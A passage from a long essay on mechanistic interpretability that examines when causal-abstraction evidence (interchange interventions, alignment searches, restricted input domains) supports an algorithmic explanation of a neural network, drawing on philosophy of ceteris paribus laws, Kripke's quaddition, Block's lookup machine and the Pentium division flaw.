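One commenter replied that no finite test could avoid this. For any algorithm that fits a model on a finite list of inputs, someone can build another model that behaves identically on the list and differently on one further input, much as the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined a rule that agrees with addition on every sum anyone has done so far. The post's author agreed and called this unsurprising, but mainly objected that the account misdescribes M even on the two inputs where it fits.

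Another commenter defended explanations that hold only on narrow sets of inputs. Networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work on almost all inputs but fail on adversarial ones that are easy to construct, and researchers still want to explain the typical case. The commenter proposed making the condition, here "x₁ = x₂", part of the explanation. The author replied that the condition is enough to make the explanation's predictions correct, but that this doesn't make it a good mechanistic explanation on those inputs.

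The argument is correct for this example. Under the condition, the output does equal the value that both inputs share. But the claim that this value comes from X₂ is still false, because no path leads from X₂ to the output on any input. The condition only removes the inputs that would have refuted this claim, rather than limiting it to cases where it holds. A researcher could also find the error without new inputs by checking which input X₃ is connected to.

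### A site that carries part of the answer

Trained networks can produce the same mistake. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to read six symbols, t₀ to t₅, and answer whether "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" is true, where

- o₁ means that t₂ and t₄ differ.
- o₂ means that t₀ and t₅ differ.
- o₃ means that t₁ and t₃ are the same.

The model was right on 99.7 percent of test inputs. Li and colleagues deliberately started with an algorithm whose only variable is the final answer. Distributed alignment search found an almost perfect match for this variable at the end of the prompt, but also a candidate at an earlier position in layer 7, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78.

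The grouping method showed that the well-explained inputs were mostly those on which "o₁ and o₂" is false and the full answer is therefore o₃. A separate search over all the variables confirmed that the earlier site carries o₃.

The site comes too early in the input to carry the full answer. If each symbol and punctuation mark takes up one position, the site is the comma after t₃. GPT-2 has not yet processed t₄ or t₅ at that point, so the site cannot encode o₁ or o₂.

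A site that carries only o₃ should also score close to 0.78. After a swap, the network combines the base's "o₁ and o₂" with the source's o₃, whereas the algorithm predicts the source's full answer. The two differ only if o₃ is false on the source and "o₁ and o₂" has different values on the two inputs. If o₁, o₂ and o₃ are each true half the time, the expected score is

1 − ½ × (2 × ¼ × ¾) ≈ 0.81.

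A score of 0.78 might suggest that the site carries the answer with some noise, but a different variable explains it just as well.

On the remaining inputs, "o₁ and o₂" is true, so the answer is always "true". Li and colleagues report a high IIA within this group too, but this result is trivial because no swap should change the answer.

The failed swaps between the groups were more informative because they led Li and colleagues to add "o₁ and o₂" as a variable. They then found a nearly perfect match for it at a later position. Repeating the procedure on an imperfect site for that variable led them to o₁. They concluded that the network computes "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" rather than "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)", although the two formulas give the same output on every input.

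### A language subspace that works within one language

Li and colleagues' second example concerns facts about cities in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should complete a prompt such as "People in Paris speak" with the language. They looked for a subspace in layer 14 that carries only the city's language. Their version of distributed alignment search rewards swaps that transfer the language and swaps that leave answers about other facts, such as the city's country or time zone, unchanged.

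The subspace had an IIA of only 14.3 percent on held-out examples. The grouping method then found two groups with an IIA of about 98 percent, one dominated by English-speaking cities and the other by Spanish-speaking cities. Swaps between languages mostly failed.

Li and colleagues describe the subspace as highly faithful for these two languages, but conclude that it does not represent language in general. Calling it highly faithful is too generous. If the base and source are both English-speaking cities, the algorithm predicts that the answer will still be "English" after the swap, so a subspace unrelated to language would also score close to 100 percent.

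Such a subspace would produce the same groups, because its swaps would succeed exactly when the two cities share a language. The model's answers after failed swaps could help test this explanation. If the model usually still outputs the base city's language, the subspace probably has little influence on language. If it outputs some third language, the subspace has an influence, but not the one the algorithm describes.

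Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on sparse autoencoder features, and it assigned new cities to the right group with 90 percent accuracy. This shows that the layer contains information about language, but not that the subspace carries it.

### What a restriction can remove

In each of these cases, the restriction removes the variation that the claim is about.

| Restricted set | Claim | What the restriction removes |
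|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ equal | X₂ drives the output | any difference between X₁ and X₂ |
| "o₁ and o₂" false | the site carries the full answer | any difference between the answer and o₃ |
| "o₁ and o₂" true | the site carries the full answer | any change in the answer |
| English-speaking cities | the subspace carries the language | any change in the language |

Researchers can detect the last two cases by counting how many of the successful swaps should have changed the answer. In both, the count is zero. Geiger, Lu and colleagues had already required at least one such swap in 2021, but one is a weak safeguard in a large group.

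The first two cases pass this check because X₂ and the full answer vary within the restricted set. But another variable varies with them. To find the error, a researcher has to think of that variable and test inputs on which it differs from X₂ or the full answer.

Some restrictions avoid this defect. The positional algorithm for lists fits best on questions about the first three clauses and the last one. Position still takes four values there, so many swaps should change the answer, and a site with no influence would fail those swaps.

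### Many accounts of one small network

As in Hadad and colleagues' "exclusive or" example, testing every input does not always leave only one account. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions, so that they could list every candidate explanation instead of searching for a good one. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes the "exclusive or" of two inputs. They tested two algorithms:

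- Compute "at least one is true" and "not both are true", then combine them with "and".
- Compute "only the first is true" and "only the second is true", then combine them with "or".

Both algorithms had alignments with an IIA of 1, 159 in total. The score covers all 16 combinations of base and source, so no inputs were left out. The network also contained 85 circuits that each gave the right answer on their own. On average, there were 536 consistent ways to assign logical functions to a circuit's units.

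The ambiguity grew with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of perfect alignments, but only up to four functions.

Some of these alternatives differ only in notation. In one network that Méloux and colleagues describe in full, 4 of 56 candidate formulas fit, but swapping "true" and "false" in the intermediate variables makes the first two identical. The two algorithms above conflict more seriously, because no such swap turns "at least one is true" into "only the first is true".

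Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with several explanations that all work. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. But someone who wants to know how the network arrives at its answer needs stricter criteria. Simplicity alone did not single out one explanation in the paper's experiments.

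### A theorem about unrestricted alignments

The choice of alignments also matters. Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations of a layer's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the translation, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five assumptions:

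1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list is infinite.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interchange interventions.

Such a translation can work as a lookup table. Let V be the algorithm's intermediate variable. By the second assumption, a layer's activations identify the input x, so the translation can rewrite them as a pair, (V(x), x). A swap then combines the source input's value of V with the base input's x. If the two inputs have different values of V, no actual input produces this pair, so the translation's designer can map it back to any unused activation. The designer chooses one that makes the network give the answer the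 algorithm predicts, which the third assumption makes possible. The translation then carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only converts the chosen activation into an output.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a search could find such translations. On hierarchical equality, rotations again did much worse in the third layer, but a reversible neural network, which is a more flexible translation, fit the two equality variables almost perfectly in all three layers. With this translation, IIA exceeded 80 percent even in networks with random weights.

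They then tested the Pythia language models, which have published versions from many stages of training, on the indirect-object task. The proposed variable records the order in which the two names appear. In the model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible translation had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. This kind of translation also fit smaller models that never learned the task. These models violate the fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the theorem's conditions. The fit of rotations, by contrast, improved roughly as the model's own performance did.

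In the experiments on the equality task, the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed near 50 percent with every translation. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the translation's limited capacity. When they fitted the translation for the indirect-object task on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but a search on limited data may not find one that works for other inputs.

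The dilemma in the title is about which translations to allow. If we allow any translation, we learn almost nothing from a perfect fit. This theorem doesn't apply if we allow only rotations, but that restriction assumes that networks store variables in linear directions, and some may not.

### The reply from Geiger, Harding and Icard

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and connect it to an old debate in philosophy. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that on a naive definition of computation, almost any physical system implements almost any program. Many philosophers hoped that causal requirements would prevent this. The theorem shows that causal requirements are not enough if any translation counts.

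They first respond that the result may be less damaging than it looks. The translation shows how to manipulate the network in terms of meaningful variables, such as "the first pair is equal", and how to change one variable while leaving others alone. On a widely held view of causal explanation, explaining something means identifying what one could change to control it, so it could be good news that such controls always exist. They concede that this argument weakens when the manipulations are too complicated to find or carry out, as Sutter and colleagues' experiments suggest they often are.

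A circuit of their own shows how permissive this response is. The circuit solves hierarchical equality by computing the answer from all four objects in a single step. It also computes whether the first pair is equal, but never uses the result. The two-step algorithm still fits under a suitable translation. The algorithm's second variable, "the second pair is equal", corresponds to a comparison between the unused result and the final answer. To make the first variable false, a researcher must change the unused result and also replace the function that computes the answer with one that uses only the second pair. Most people would say that this replacement adds the two-step method to a circuit that did not have it.

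Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that intuition. They answer that it is hard to see what more someone could demand if they want to explain only one precisely defined relation between inputs and outputs. But researchers rarely want only that, because they see a small sample of a system's behavior and the task usually extends beyond it. They therefore need translations that help predict new cases, which justifies limiting the translations more strictly, perhaps to rotations or other linear ones.

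This reply makes the standard depend on the purpose of the explanation, and it leaves the puzzle with two equal inputs partly open. If the purpose covers only (0, 0) and (1, 1), the account that names X₂ is correct on every permitted question. The post's author would still reject it, because they want to know which input the output comes from. The disagreement is about whether an explanation has to identify that input correctly when no permitted test depends on it.

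### Linear alignments can also find the wrong variable

Allowing only linear translations does not fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a search can combine two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. Swapping activations along a combination of the two makes the first direction appear to control the second.

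Their thought experiment uses a language model that chooses "is" or "are" correctly. They add a unit that records whether the subject is male (−1) or female (+1) and connect it to nothing. Suppose a second direction controls the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive values for "are", and "the man" and "the woman" both have the value −0.5. Their states are then (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). Replacing the component of "the man" along the diagonal between the two directions with that of "the woman" moves "the man" to (0, 0.5). The second value is now positive, so the model chooses "are", as if a female subject required a plural verb.

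The copying network that Makelov and colleagues built has the same structure, except that its second unit is zero on every input. The direction that controls the verb is active in normal use, so checking for units that are inactive on natural inputs might not catch this error.

Sutter and colleagues found such alignments in real models. They allowed a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. In Pythia 1B, a subject's gender then appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

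The second case tests a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously, that Llama 3.1 8B uses a "carry the one" variable. Rotations had failed to align this variable well, but the more flexible alignment gave strong control over the tens digit. To test whether the model needs the aligned subspace, Sutter and colleagues removed it. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.1 percent on average. They acknowledge that other components may have compensated for the loss, so the test is strong evidence but not proof. They could also use the same distinction between sums with and without a carry to shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which a correct account of carrying would not predict.

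They conclude that high accuracy under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a correct account. The model may still have a carry variable, perhaps in a form that linear alignments cannot find.

### What wider inputs can and cannot settle

More varied inputs help distinguish two accounts when the accounts predict different results on some input or swap that the original set left out. The input (1, 0) refutes the account that names X₂. Swaps between English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities show that the subspace does not transfer language, and tests on new names show when a translation fits only the old ones.

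Testing a wider range of inputs does not help when the rival accounts agree on all of them. Méloux and colleagues had already used every combination of true and false inputs. More addition problems would not necessarily expose the false carry variable, since the alignment also worked on held-out problems. Researchers then need other evidence, such as the effect of removing the proposed site or the connections between units, or a principled limit on the alignments they allow.

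A failure on a new input also doesn't show what the network was doing on the old ones. Suppose a second model first checks whether X₁ and X₂ are equal. If they are, it copies X₄, which comes from X₂, to the output. If they differ, it copies X₃, which comes from X₁. Its output equals X₁ on all four inputs, as in M, so the account that names X₂ fails on (1, 0) in both models. But in the second model, the output does come from X₂ whenever the inputs are equal, so the condition "x₁ = x₂" correctly states where the account applies. An internal swap can distinguish the models. Copying the value of X₄ from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0) changes the second model's output to 1 but leaves M's output at 0.

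## When a ceteris paribus restriction leaves an explanation intact

The condition "x₁ = x₂" correctly limits the account that names X₂ in one of the two models just described, but in the other model that account is false even where the condition holds. Scientists in most fields attach conditions to their generalizations. Since the 1980s, philosophers of science have argued about when such a condition leaves a real explanation intact and when it only protects a false claim.

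### Generalizations with exceptions

A ceteris paribus generalization holds only if other things are equal, so the result it predicts sometimes does not occur even when everything it mentions is in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) distinguishes two readings of the phrase, one requiring factors that the generalization leaves out to be absent and the other requiring them to stay constant.

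Hooke's law, a standard example from physics, states that a spring pulls back with a force proportional to its extension x, or F = −kx, where k measures the spring's stiffness. A spring that pulls with 5 newtons at an extension of 10 centimeters pulls with 10 newtons at 20 centimeters. If someone stretches it too far, the metal deforms permanently and the force is no longer proportional to the extension.

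The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. It ignores the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. The van der Waals equation corrects for both. For one mole of gas, it is

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT,

where a reflects the attraction between the molecules and b their size. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 350 kelvin in 25 liters, both equations give a pressure of 1.16 bar. In 0.2 liters, the ideal gas law gives 146 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 94.

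The ideal gas law explains why heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure inside, provided the gas is thin enough. Philosophers disagree about how the law can explain this when it doesn't hold for all gases.

### False or empty

Adding "other things being equal" to a generalization can make it true, but may also leave it with no content. *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts 1999) discusses a version of this problem from the philosopher Marc Lange. A metal bar expands in proportion to its rise in temperature, but not if someone is hammering on its ends, so the law of thermal expansion is false without a qualification. Nobody can list everything that might stop a bar from expanding. But if the qualification is simply "unless something interferes", the law seems to mean only that the bar expands unless it doesn't.

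Claims about networks face the same problem. The claim "the network compares the two pairs" is false if the network fails to do so on a single input, but adding "except where it doesn't" makes the claim true of every network.

Lange answers that people in a field share an understanding of what counts as interference, though they could never write it all down. His *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* gives an example from the eighteenth-century British navy. Only aristocrats were commissioned officers, unless the man was an aristocrat's protégé, there was fraud, he had shown unusual gallantry as a sailor, "or something like that". Earman and Roberts object that astrologers could defend themselves the same way, by claiming a trained sense of when birth dates determine character. A community could also quietly change what it counts as interference as new data arrive. The objection also applies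 to language models. The indirect-object circuit did badly on sentences about kisses and necklaces, which were ordinary English and which nobody had named as exceptions in advance.

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey (1995) tried to give the clause a content without relying on a list. As Earman and Roberts restate the proposal, "other things being equal, every F is G" is true and not empty under three conditions:

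- F and G are properties that can appear in a law.
- Whenever an F is not G, some other fact helps explain why, and that fact also explains something besides this failure.
- In at least one actual case, either the law explains why an F is G, or an independent fact of this kind explains why it is not.

The hammering qualifies because it also explains the dents in the bar, unlike a force that someone invents only to explain the exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the ceteris paribus clause, on this account, as a promise to find such a fact for every exception.

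Earman and Roberts show that these conditions are too weak, because they allow the absurd claim that, other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity. A rubber ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains some of its thermal properties. The same is true of every other sphere that doesn't conduct. The conditions don't require that being spherical makes any difference to conducting electricity, and Earman and Roberts doubt that anyone can add this requirement without already relying on the idea of a law.

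A wrong algorithm for a network would just as easily pass a test that requires whatever explains each exception to explain other outputs too. The network is a deterministic program, so its weights explain every output that contradicts the algorithm and many other outputs. In the trained equality network, the algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object failed on about half of the swaps. The network's arithmetic explains each failure, but the algorithm is still wrong.

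Earman and Roberts reject ceteris paribus laws altogether. They point out that scientists can often state the condition they need. In Carl Hempel's example of two bodies moving under Newton's laws, it is enough to assume that the total force on each body equals the other's gravitational pull, without ruling out magnets, friction and angels one by one. A condition that scientists can state belongs in the claim, which makes the ceteris paribus clause unnecessary. If they can't state it, Earman and Roberts argue, there is no definite claim to test. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) add that "ceteris paribus" in scientific work serves to point to more respectable claims.

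### Holding under a range of changes

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) avoids the dilemma by dropping the assumption that explanations must cite exceptionless laws. In his view, a generalization can explain if it is invariant, meaning it would still hold under at least some interventions on its own variables. We can then use it to work out what would have happened if things had been different. The ideal gas law explains the pressure in a rigid container because it also gives the pressure that other temperatures would have produced. The law can do this within a certain range, its domain of invariance, even though it fails at very high pressures.

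A change to X counts as an intervention for testing whether X affects Y only if any effect it has on Y goes through X, and it does not coincide with changes in Y's other causes. For example, a drop in air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and brings a storm. The drop is not an intervention on the reading, because it also affects the weather directly. Fixing the barometer's needle at a low reading is an intervention, and it does not bring a storm.

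Under this definition, it is wrong to explain the output by X₂ when the model computes it from X₁. Changing the input from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is not an intervention on X₂, because it also changes X₁. Changing only X₂ would give (0, 1), which the restriction excludes, and the output would stay at 0. The explanation that names X₂ is therefore not invariant under any intervention on X₂.

Woodward specifies the domain separately from the generalization, rather than building it in, as in "wherever the forces between molecules are negligible, PV = nRT". He does so because scientists often know that a case lies inside a domain without knowing where the domain ends. Nineteenth-century physicists could explain electrical phenomena with Maxwell's equations without knowing that the equations fail at scales where quantum effects matter. Biologists similarly check case by case whether a pair of genes obeys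 Mendel's law of segregation, which gives each gene a probability of 0.5 of ending up in a given sperm or egg cell. A gene for taillessness in house mice, for example, violates the law. Because the domain is specified separately, a vague boundary makes only the description of the domain vague, and the generalization remains precise.

Woodward later defended the same view in *There Is No Such Thing as a Ceteris Paribus Law* (2002). According to *Ceteris paribus conditions and the interventionist account of causality*, he claims there that a causal statement can be scientifically legitimate without being a law or having a ceteris paribus clause.

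### Shallow and deep explanations

Invariance comes in degrees. A driver can explain a car's speed by how far the gas pedal is pressed, but this relationship changes on a hill, in a headwind or after a mechanic adjusts the engine. Engineering principles that cover all these changes explain the speed more deeply. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003) describes several ways one explanation can be deeper than another. Perhaps the most fundamental is to turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall to its duration by h = 4.9t², in meters and seconds, but only near the surface of the Earth. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so they also give the relationship on Mars.

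The hand-built equality network allows the same step. Replace its fixed weight of 0.99 with a variable w between 0 and 1. If both pairs are unequal and s is the larger of the two differences, the network wrongly answers "no match" when

s ÷ t > (1 + w) ÷ (1 − w).

The limit is 19 for w = 0.9, 199 for w = 0.99, and about 2 million for the weight of 0.999999 in Geiger's code. The two-step algorithm is a shallower explanation than this formula because it doesn't show where the network fails or how the failures would change with a different weight. Below the limit, though, the algorithm correctly predicts what happens when someone changes one of the pairs, just as Galileo's law works near the ground.

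A wide domain is no help if it is full of gaps. Hitchcock and Woodward alter the law of free fall so that it is correct only at a few chosen heights. For 10, 20 and 30 meters, the altered law would be

h + (h − 10)(h − 20)(h − 30) = 4.9t².

The added product is zero at the chosen heights. At 15 meters it is 375, so the formula gives the time a fall from 390 meters would take. Hitchcock and Woodward conclude that such a law explains nothing, not even a fall from 10 meters. They suggest that a generalization must hold throughout some neighborhood of the actual values to be explanatory.

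The sets of sentences on which BERT always agreed with a proposed algorithm could have the same defect. A set might contain a sentence but none of the sentences that differ from it by one word. Sentences have no natural distance between them, so a researcher who applies the neighborhood test has to decide whether, for example, a different name or an extra clause counts as a small change.

### Which mechanism the claim is about

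Strevens (2012), in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, keeps the clause but gives it definite content. A causal hypothesis is about a particular mechanism, which he calls its target. The clause limits the hypothesis to cases in which the mechanism has what it needs to operate, nothing interferes with it, and nothing reverses its effect. Scientists do not have to know all these conditions, just as people could talk about gold before they understood its nature. The conditions can specify what must go right without listing everything that might go wrong.

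Strevens gives the example of an imaginary population of gray ravens. Biologists find them and reject the hypothesis that ravens are black. Decades later, they discover that a pollutant in the birds' habitat blocks the development of black feathers. Strevens argues that they would then regard the gray birds as irrelevant to the hypothesis, because it was about the ravens' natural coloring mechanism.

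Some hypotheses are false even with a ceteris paribus clause. After the Second World War, many economists believed that higher inflation goes with lower unemployment, until both rose together. A mechanism that fits their hypothesis exists, but it requires people's expectations of inflation to stay constant. Strevens still counts the hypothesis as false, because the economists meant it to describe the mechanisms that actually drove post-war economies, where expectations easily changed.

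Scientists can pick out a mechanism they do not yet understand by pointing to examples of its effects. Henrietta Leavitt found that a group of variable stars shared a pattern of changing brightness, and her hypothesis covered all stars that vary for the same reason. A researcher could likewise refer to whatever mechanism produces a model's answers on a certain set of prompts. This works only if a single mechanism is responsible for nearly all the examples. Some patients with diabetes have high blood sugar because they produce no insulin, and others because their cells respond poorly to it. A hypothesis about "the" mechanism of diabetes therefore does not refer to a single mechanism, although it may still be useful. Rai and colleagues' mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts shows that a faithfulness score can be high even when more than one mechanism produces a language model's answers.

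### Addition and quaddition

A clause about successful operation seems to presuppose that we know what the system is supposed to do. Saul Kripke raised this difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined a person who has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57, and who now faces 68 + 57. The expected answer is 125. A skeptic suggests that the person's rule was never addition, but quaddition:

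x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

By this rule, the answer is 5. Everything the person has calculated so far fits both rules.

One response is that the person means addition because they are disposed to answer with the sum. But people make mistakes, and some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime. The disposition therefore matches addition only under ideal conditions, such as a larger brain and a longer life. Kripke objected that nobody knows what a person with such a brain would do. We could define the ideal conditions as those in which the person correctly follows the rule they mean, but that would assume an answer to the original question of which rule they mean.

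Jerry Fodor replied in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990) that this standard would also rule out the ideal gas law. Nobody knows everything that would happen if molecules were perfectly elastic and containers perfectly sealed. Scientists only need good reason to believe that volume would vary inversely with pressure under those conditions.

Fodor's reply is convincing when an independent theory of the system supplies that reason. For the hand-built equality network, the weights supply it. They give the limit of 199, which can be stated without mentioning equality or the right answer. They do not determine whether the network computes equality and makes a mistake at 200, or correctly computes another function that resembles equality. A claim restricted to ratios of at most 199 can leave that open, because the two functions agree there. Large language models are a harder case, because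 researchers have no comparable theory of them. "Inputs on which the model operates properly" may then mean only "inputs on which it agrees with the algorithm".

### The argument for domain restriction

The case for restricting an algorithm's domain, instead of rejecting the algorithm, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Generalizations with exceptions can explain.
2. An exception that has an independent explanation does not refute a generalization.
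3. A network's breakdowns can have independent explanations.
4. Therefore, an algorithm that fits a network within a domain can explain it there, even if the two disagree elsewhere.

Most of science outside fundamental physics supports the premise that generalizations with exceptions can explain. Woodward accepts this premise without accepting ceteris paribus laws, so it does not depend on them. But only some of these generalizations explain. Woodward requires them to hold under interventions on their variables, so it is not enough for an algorithm's outputs to match the network's. The algorithm must also predict the results of swaps.

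The premise about independently explained exceptions is false as it stands, as the nonconducting spheres show. Woodward gives another counterexample, the generalization that all people with a normal brain speak English with a southern US accent. Every exception can be independently explained by the language the person heard as a child. The premise becomes plausible if the generalization is already supported by cases in which changing its variables changed the result as predicted. An independent explanation can then remove an objection to the algorithm, but it cannot provide that support.

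Some failed swaps are not exceptions. Hitchcock and Woodward discuss a rule that predicts a plant's height from the amounts of water and fertilizer it receives. The rule fails if the water comes from a hose powerful enough to damage the plant, but using such a hose is not a proper intervention on the amount of water. A swap may fail in a similar way if it activates a unit that stays inactive on all natural inputs. Hitchcock and Woodward add that such cases still show a limit on how one can use the rule.

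Whether a network's breakdowns have independent explanations varies from case to case. A researcher can trivially explain any breakdown by tracing every activation that led to the wrong prediction, but that trace may account for only one failure. A more useful explanation also predicts something else, such as where further failures will occur. The formula for the equality network does this, and the untested suggestion that romantic contexts disturb the indirect-object circuit's fit might too.

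A good explanation of why an account breaks down can still count against that account. Nainani and colleagues traced the indirect-object circuit's poor fit on sentences that repeat the recipient's name to missing connections. Their explanation is well supported, but it shows that the published circuit left out something the model uses. The hammering does not show that the law of thermal expansion left anything out.

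A mechanism's parts are harder to distinguish from its operating conditions in a network than in a metal bar, because everything that affects the result is inside the network. The weight of 0.99 is part of the equality network's mechanism and also the reason it fails at 200. Strevens argues that his account needs no sharp line between parts and conditions. A claim about a network can likewise treat the limit on the ratio as a condition, as long as the algorithm correctly describes what happens when that condition holds.

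### What a legitimate restriction needs

The objections to these premises suggest three requirements:

- **One can state the restriction without listing the failures.** Otherwise the claim is empty, or its domain may be as full of gaps as that of the altered law of free fall.
- **The algorithm's variables remain free to vary.** Hitchcock and Woodward call an intervention a testing intervention only if the generalization predicts that it will change the result. A restricted set without testing interventions provides no evidence for the algorithm.
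- **A named factor accounts for the exceptions.** It should explain more than the failures themselves, and it should not be a step that the algorithm has wrongly left out.

Woodward would let a researcher use an algorithm to explain a case known to lie inside its domain, even if nobody can name the factor that makes it fail elsewhere. That is reasonable for inputs on which someone has already run the swaps. For untested inputs, a restriction without a named factor only records where the algorithm has worked so far. Such a restriction is provisional, though it may still turn out to be correct, as with Maxwell's equations before quantum theory.

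Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask for similar precision in interpretability research generally. They want researchers to state what quantity they are estimating, which interventions support the claim, which rival explanations the evidence cannot distinguish, and under what conditions the conclusion transfers to new cases. In one of their examples, a researcher makes a model refuse requests by changing its activations. This shows that the change affects refusals under the tested conditions, but not that the result generalizes to new prompts written to get around the model's refusals.

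### Three restrictions compared

The requirements give different verdicts on three restrictions from the experiments described earlier.

| Restriction | Stated without listing failures | Variables free to vary | Named factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality network: ratio of differences at most 199 | Yes | Yes, if the limit also covers swaps | Yes |
| Gemma: first three and last of ten clauses | Yes | Yes | Partly |
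| Llama's language subspace: English-speaking cities | Yes | No | No |

**The equality network.** The ratio limit has to apply to the states that swaps produce as well as to the inputs, because a swap between two inputs that the network answers correctly can combine a difference of 200 with a difference of 1. Restricting the inputs to whole numbers from 0 to 199 avoids this problem and still lets B₁ and B₂ take all four combinations of values. The ratio also explains how the failures depend on the weight, so the restriction is not just a way to exclude them. The algorithm remains a good explanation of the network under this restriction.

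**Entity binding.** The case for the positional algorithm in Gemma is weaker. If all four permitted positions are equally common, the base and source questions are about different positions in three quarters of the swaps, so the restricted set contains many testing interventions. The position signal is less precise in the middle of the list. This plausibly contributes to the exceptions, and it explains why many of the answers there come from clauses near the predicted one. But the signal loses precision gradually, so the boundary after the third clause is partly a matter of choice, and it may lie elsewhere in longer lists. One swap in ten also fails within the restricted set.

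Whether the explanation stays intact also depends on what the claim is about. Suppose a researcher claims that Gemma answers such questions by position, and means this to describe the whole process the model uses. That process mixes position with other cues, so the claim is false, much like the economists' hypothesis about inflation. If the researcher claims only that Gemma has a positional mechanism, which dominates near the ends of a list, the failures in the middle don't refute it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' formula with all three mechanisms gives a deeper explanation because it also covers the middle.

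Restricting the claim about the language subspace to English-speaking cities is easy to state, but it leaves no testing interventions. Adding Spanish-speaking cities would provide some, but most of them fail, and Li and colleagues name no factor that blocks them. Nothing yet shows that the claim has what Strevens calls a target mechanism. This could change if a researcher found a missing condition, such as a second part of the layer that has to change together with the subspace before the model switches languages.

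## The argument that the algorithm was never the mechanism

The requirements on a restriction assume that an algorithm can be right about a network on some inputs and wrong on others. One line of argument denies this. If it is sound, a single failure on a new input shows that even the equality network never ran its two-step algorithm. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To say that a network runs an algorithm is to say what it would do on further inputs, not only what it did on the tested ones.
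2. On some further inputs, the network does something else.
3. The same weights were at work on all the inputs.
4. Therefore, the algorithm never described the network, even where the two agreed.

### What a claim about an algorithm commits one to

Philosophers of computation widely accept the premise about further inputs. *How to Explain Miscomputation* (Tucker, 2018) defines a computational structure as a complete mapping from possible inputs to possible outputs. A system has that structure if the mapping correctly describes what the system does and would do in other circumstances. Tucker calls this much relatively uncontroversial. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger and colleagues) likewise requires the system and the algorithm to match in hypothetical cases as well as actual ones. Without a requirement of this kind, a sheet of paper with "12 + 13 = 25"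 written on it would count as an adding machine.

But if the requirement has no limits, it rules out too much. No pocket calculator can add numbers with a trillion digits, so none would run an addition algorithm. People who say that a calculator adds have a range of numbers in mind, and their claim covers hypothetical cases only within that range. Causal abstraction is likewise defined relative to a chosen set of interventions. Under the premise, one contradicting real input is therefore enough to refute an unrestricted claim, but not a claim whose stated range excludes that input. The other premises have to show that a failure outside the range matters inside it.

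### A machine that looks up every reply

Even correct outputs on every permitted input would not show that a network uses the algorithm. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for up to an hour. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, so a very large team could in principle list all those in which one party always replies sensibly. The machine stores this list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further remark, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far.

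The machine would reply sensibly to whatever anyone typed, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. Block compares the machine to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that the person can play chess.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behavior of Block's machine, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Whichever side is right about intelligence, the example shows that a system can match an algorithm's answers on every input without running the algorithm. A list of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 gives the right answer to every question in that range, but nothing in it carries a one. The only procedure involved is finding an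 entry. It would be false to say that the list answers 12 + 13 by column addition, although no answer in the range would expose the mistake.

An algorithm can match a network's outputs on every input and still not be the mechanism. The Pentium processor is the reverse case, because it really does run the proposed algorithm but gives wrong answers on some inputs.

### The Pentium's division flaw

In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that his computer gave a wrong value for 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441. It had a Pentium, Intel's newest processor. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructs the flaw from the transistors on the chip. The Pentium divides in a way that resembles long division, but in base 4. It first scales the divisor d to lie between 1 and 2. It then repeats three steps on a partial remainder p:

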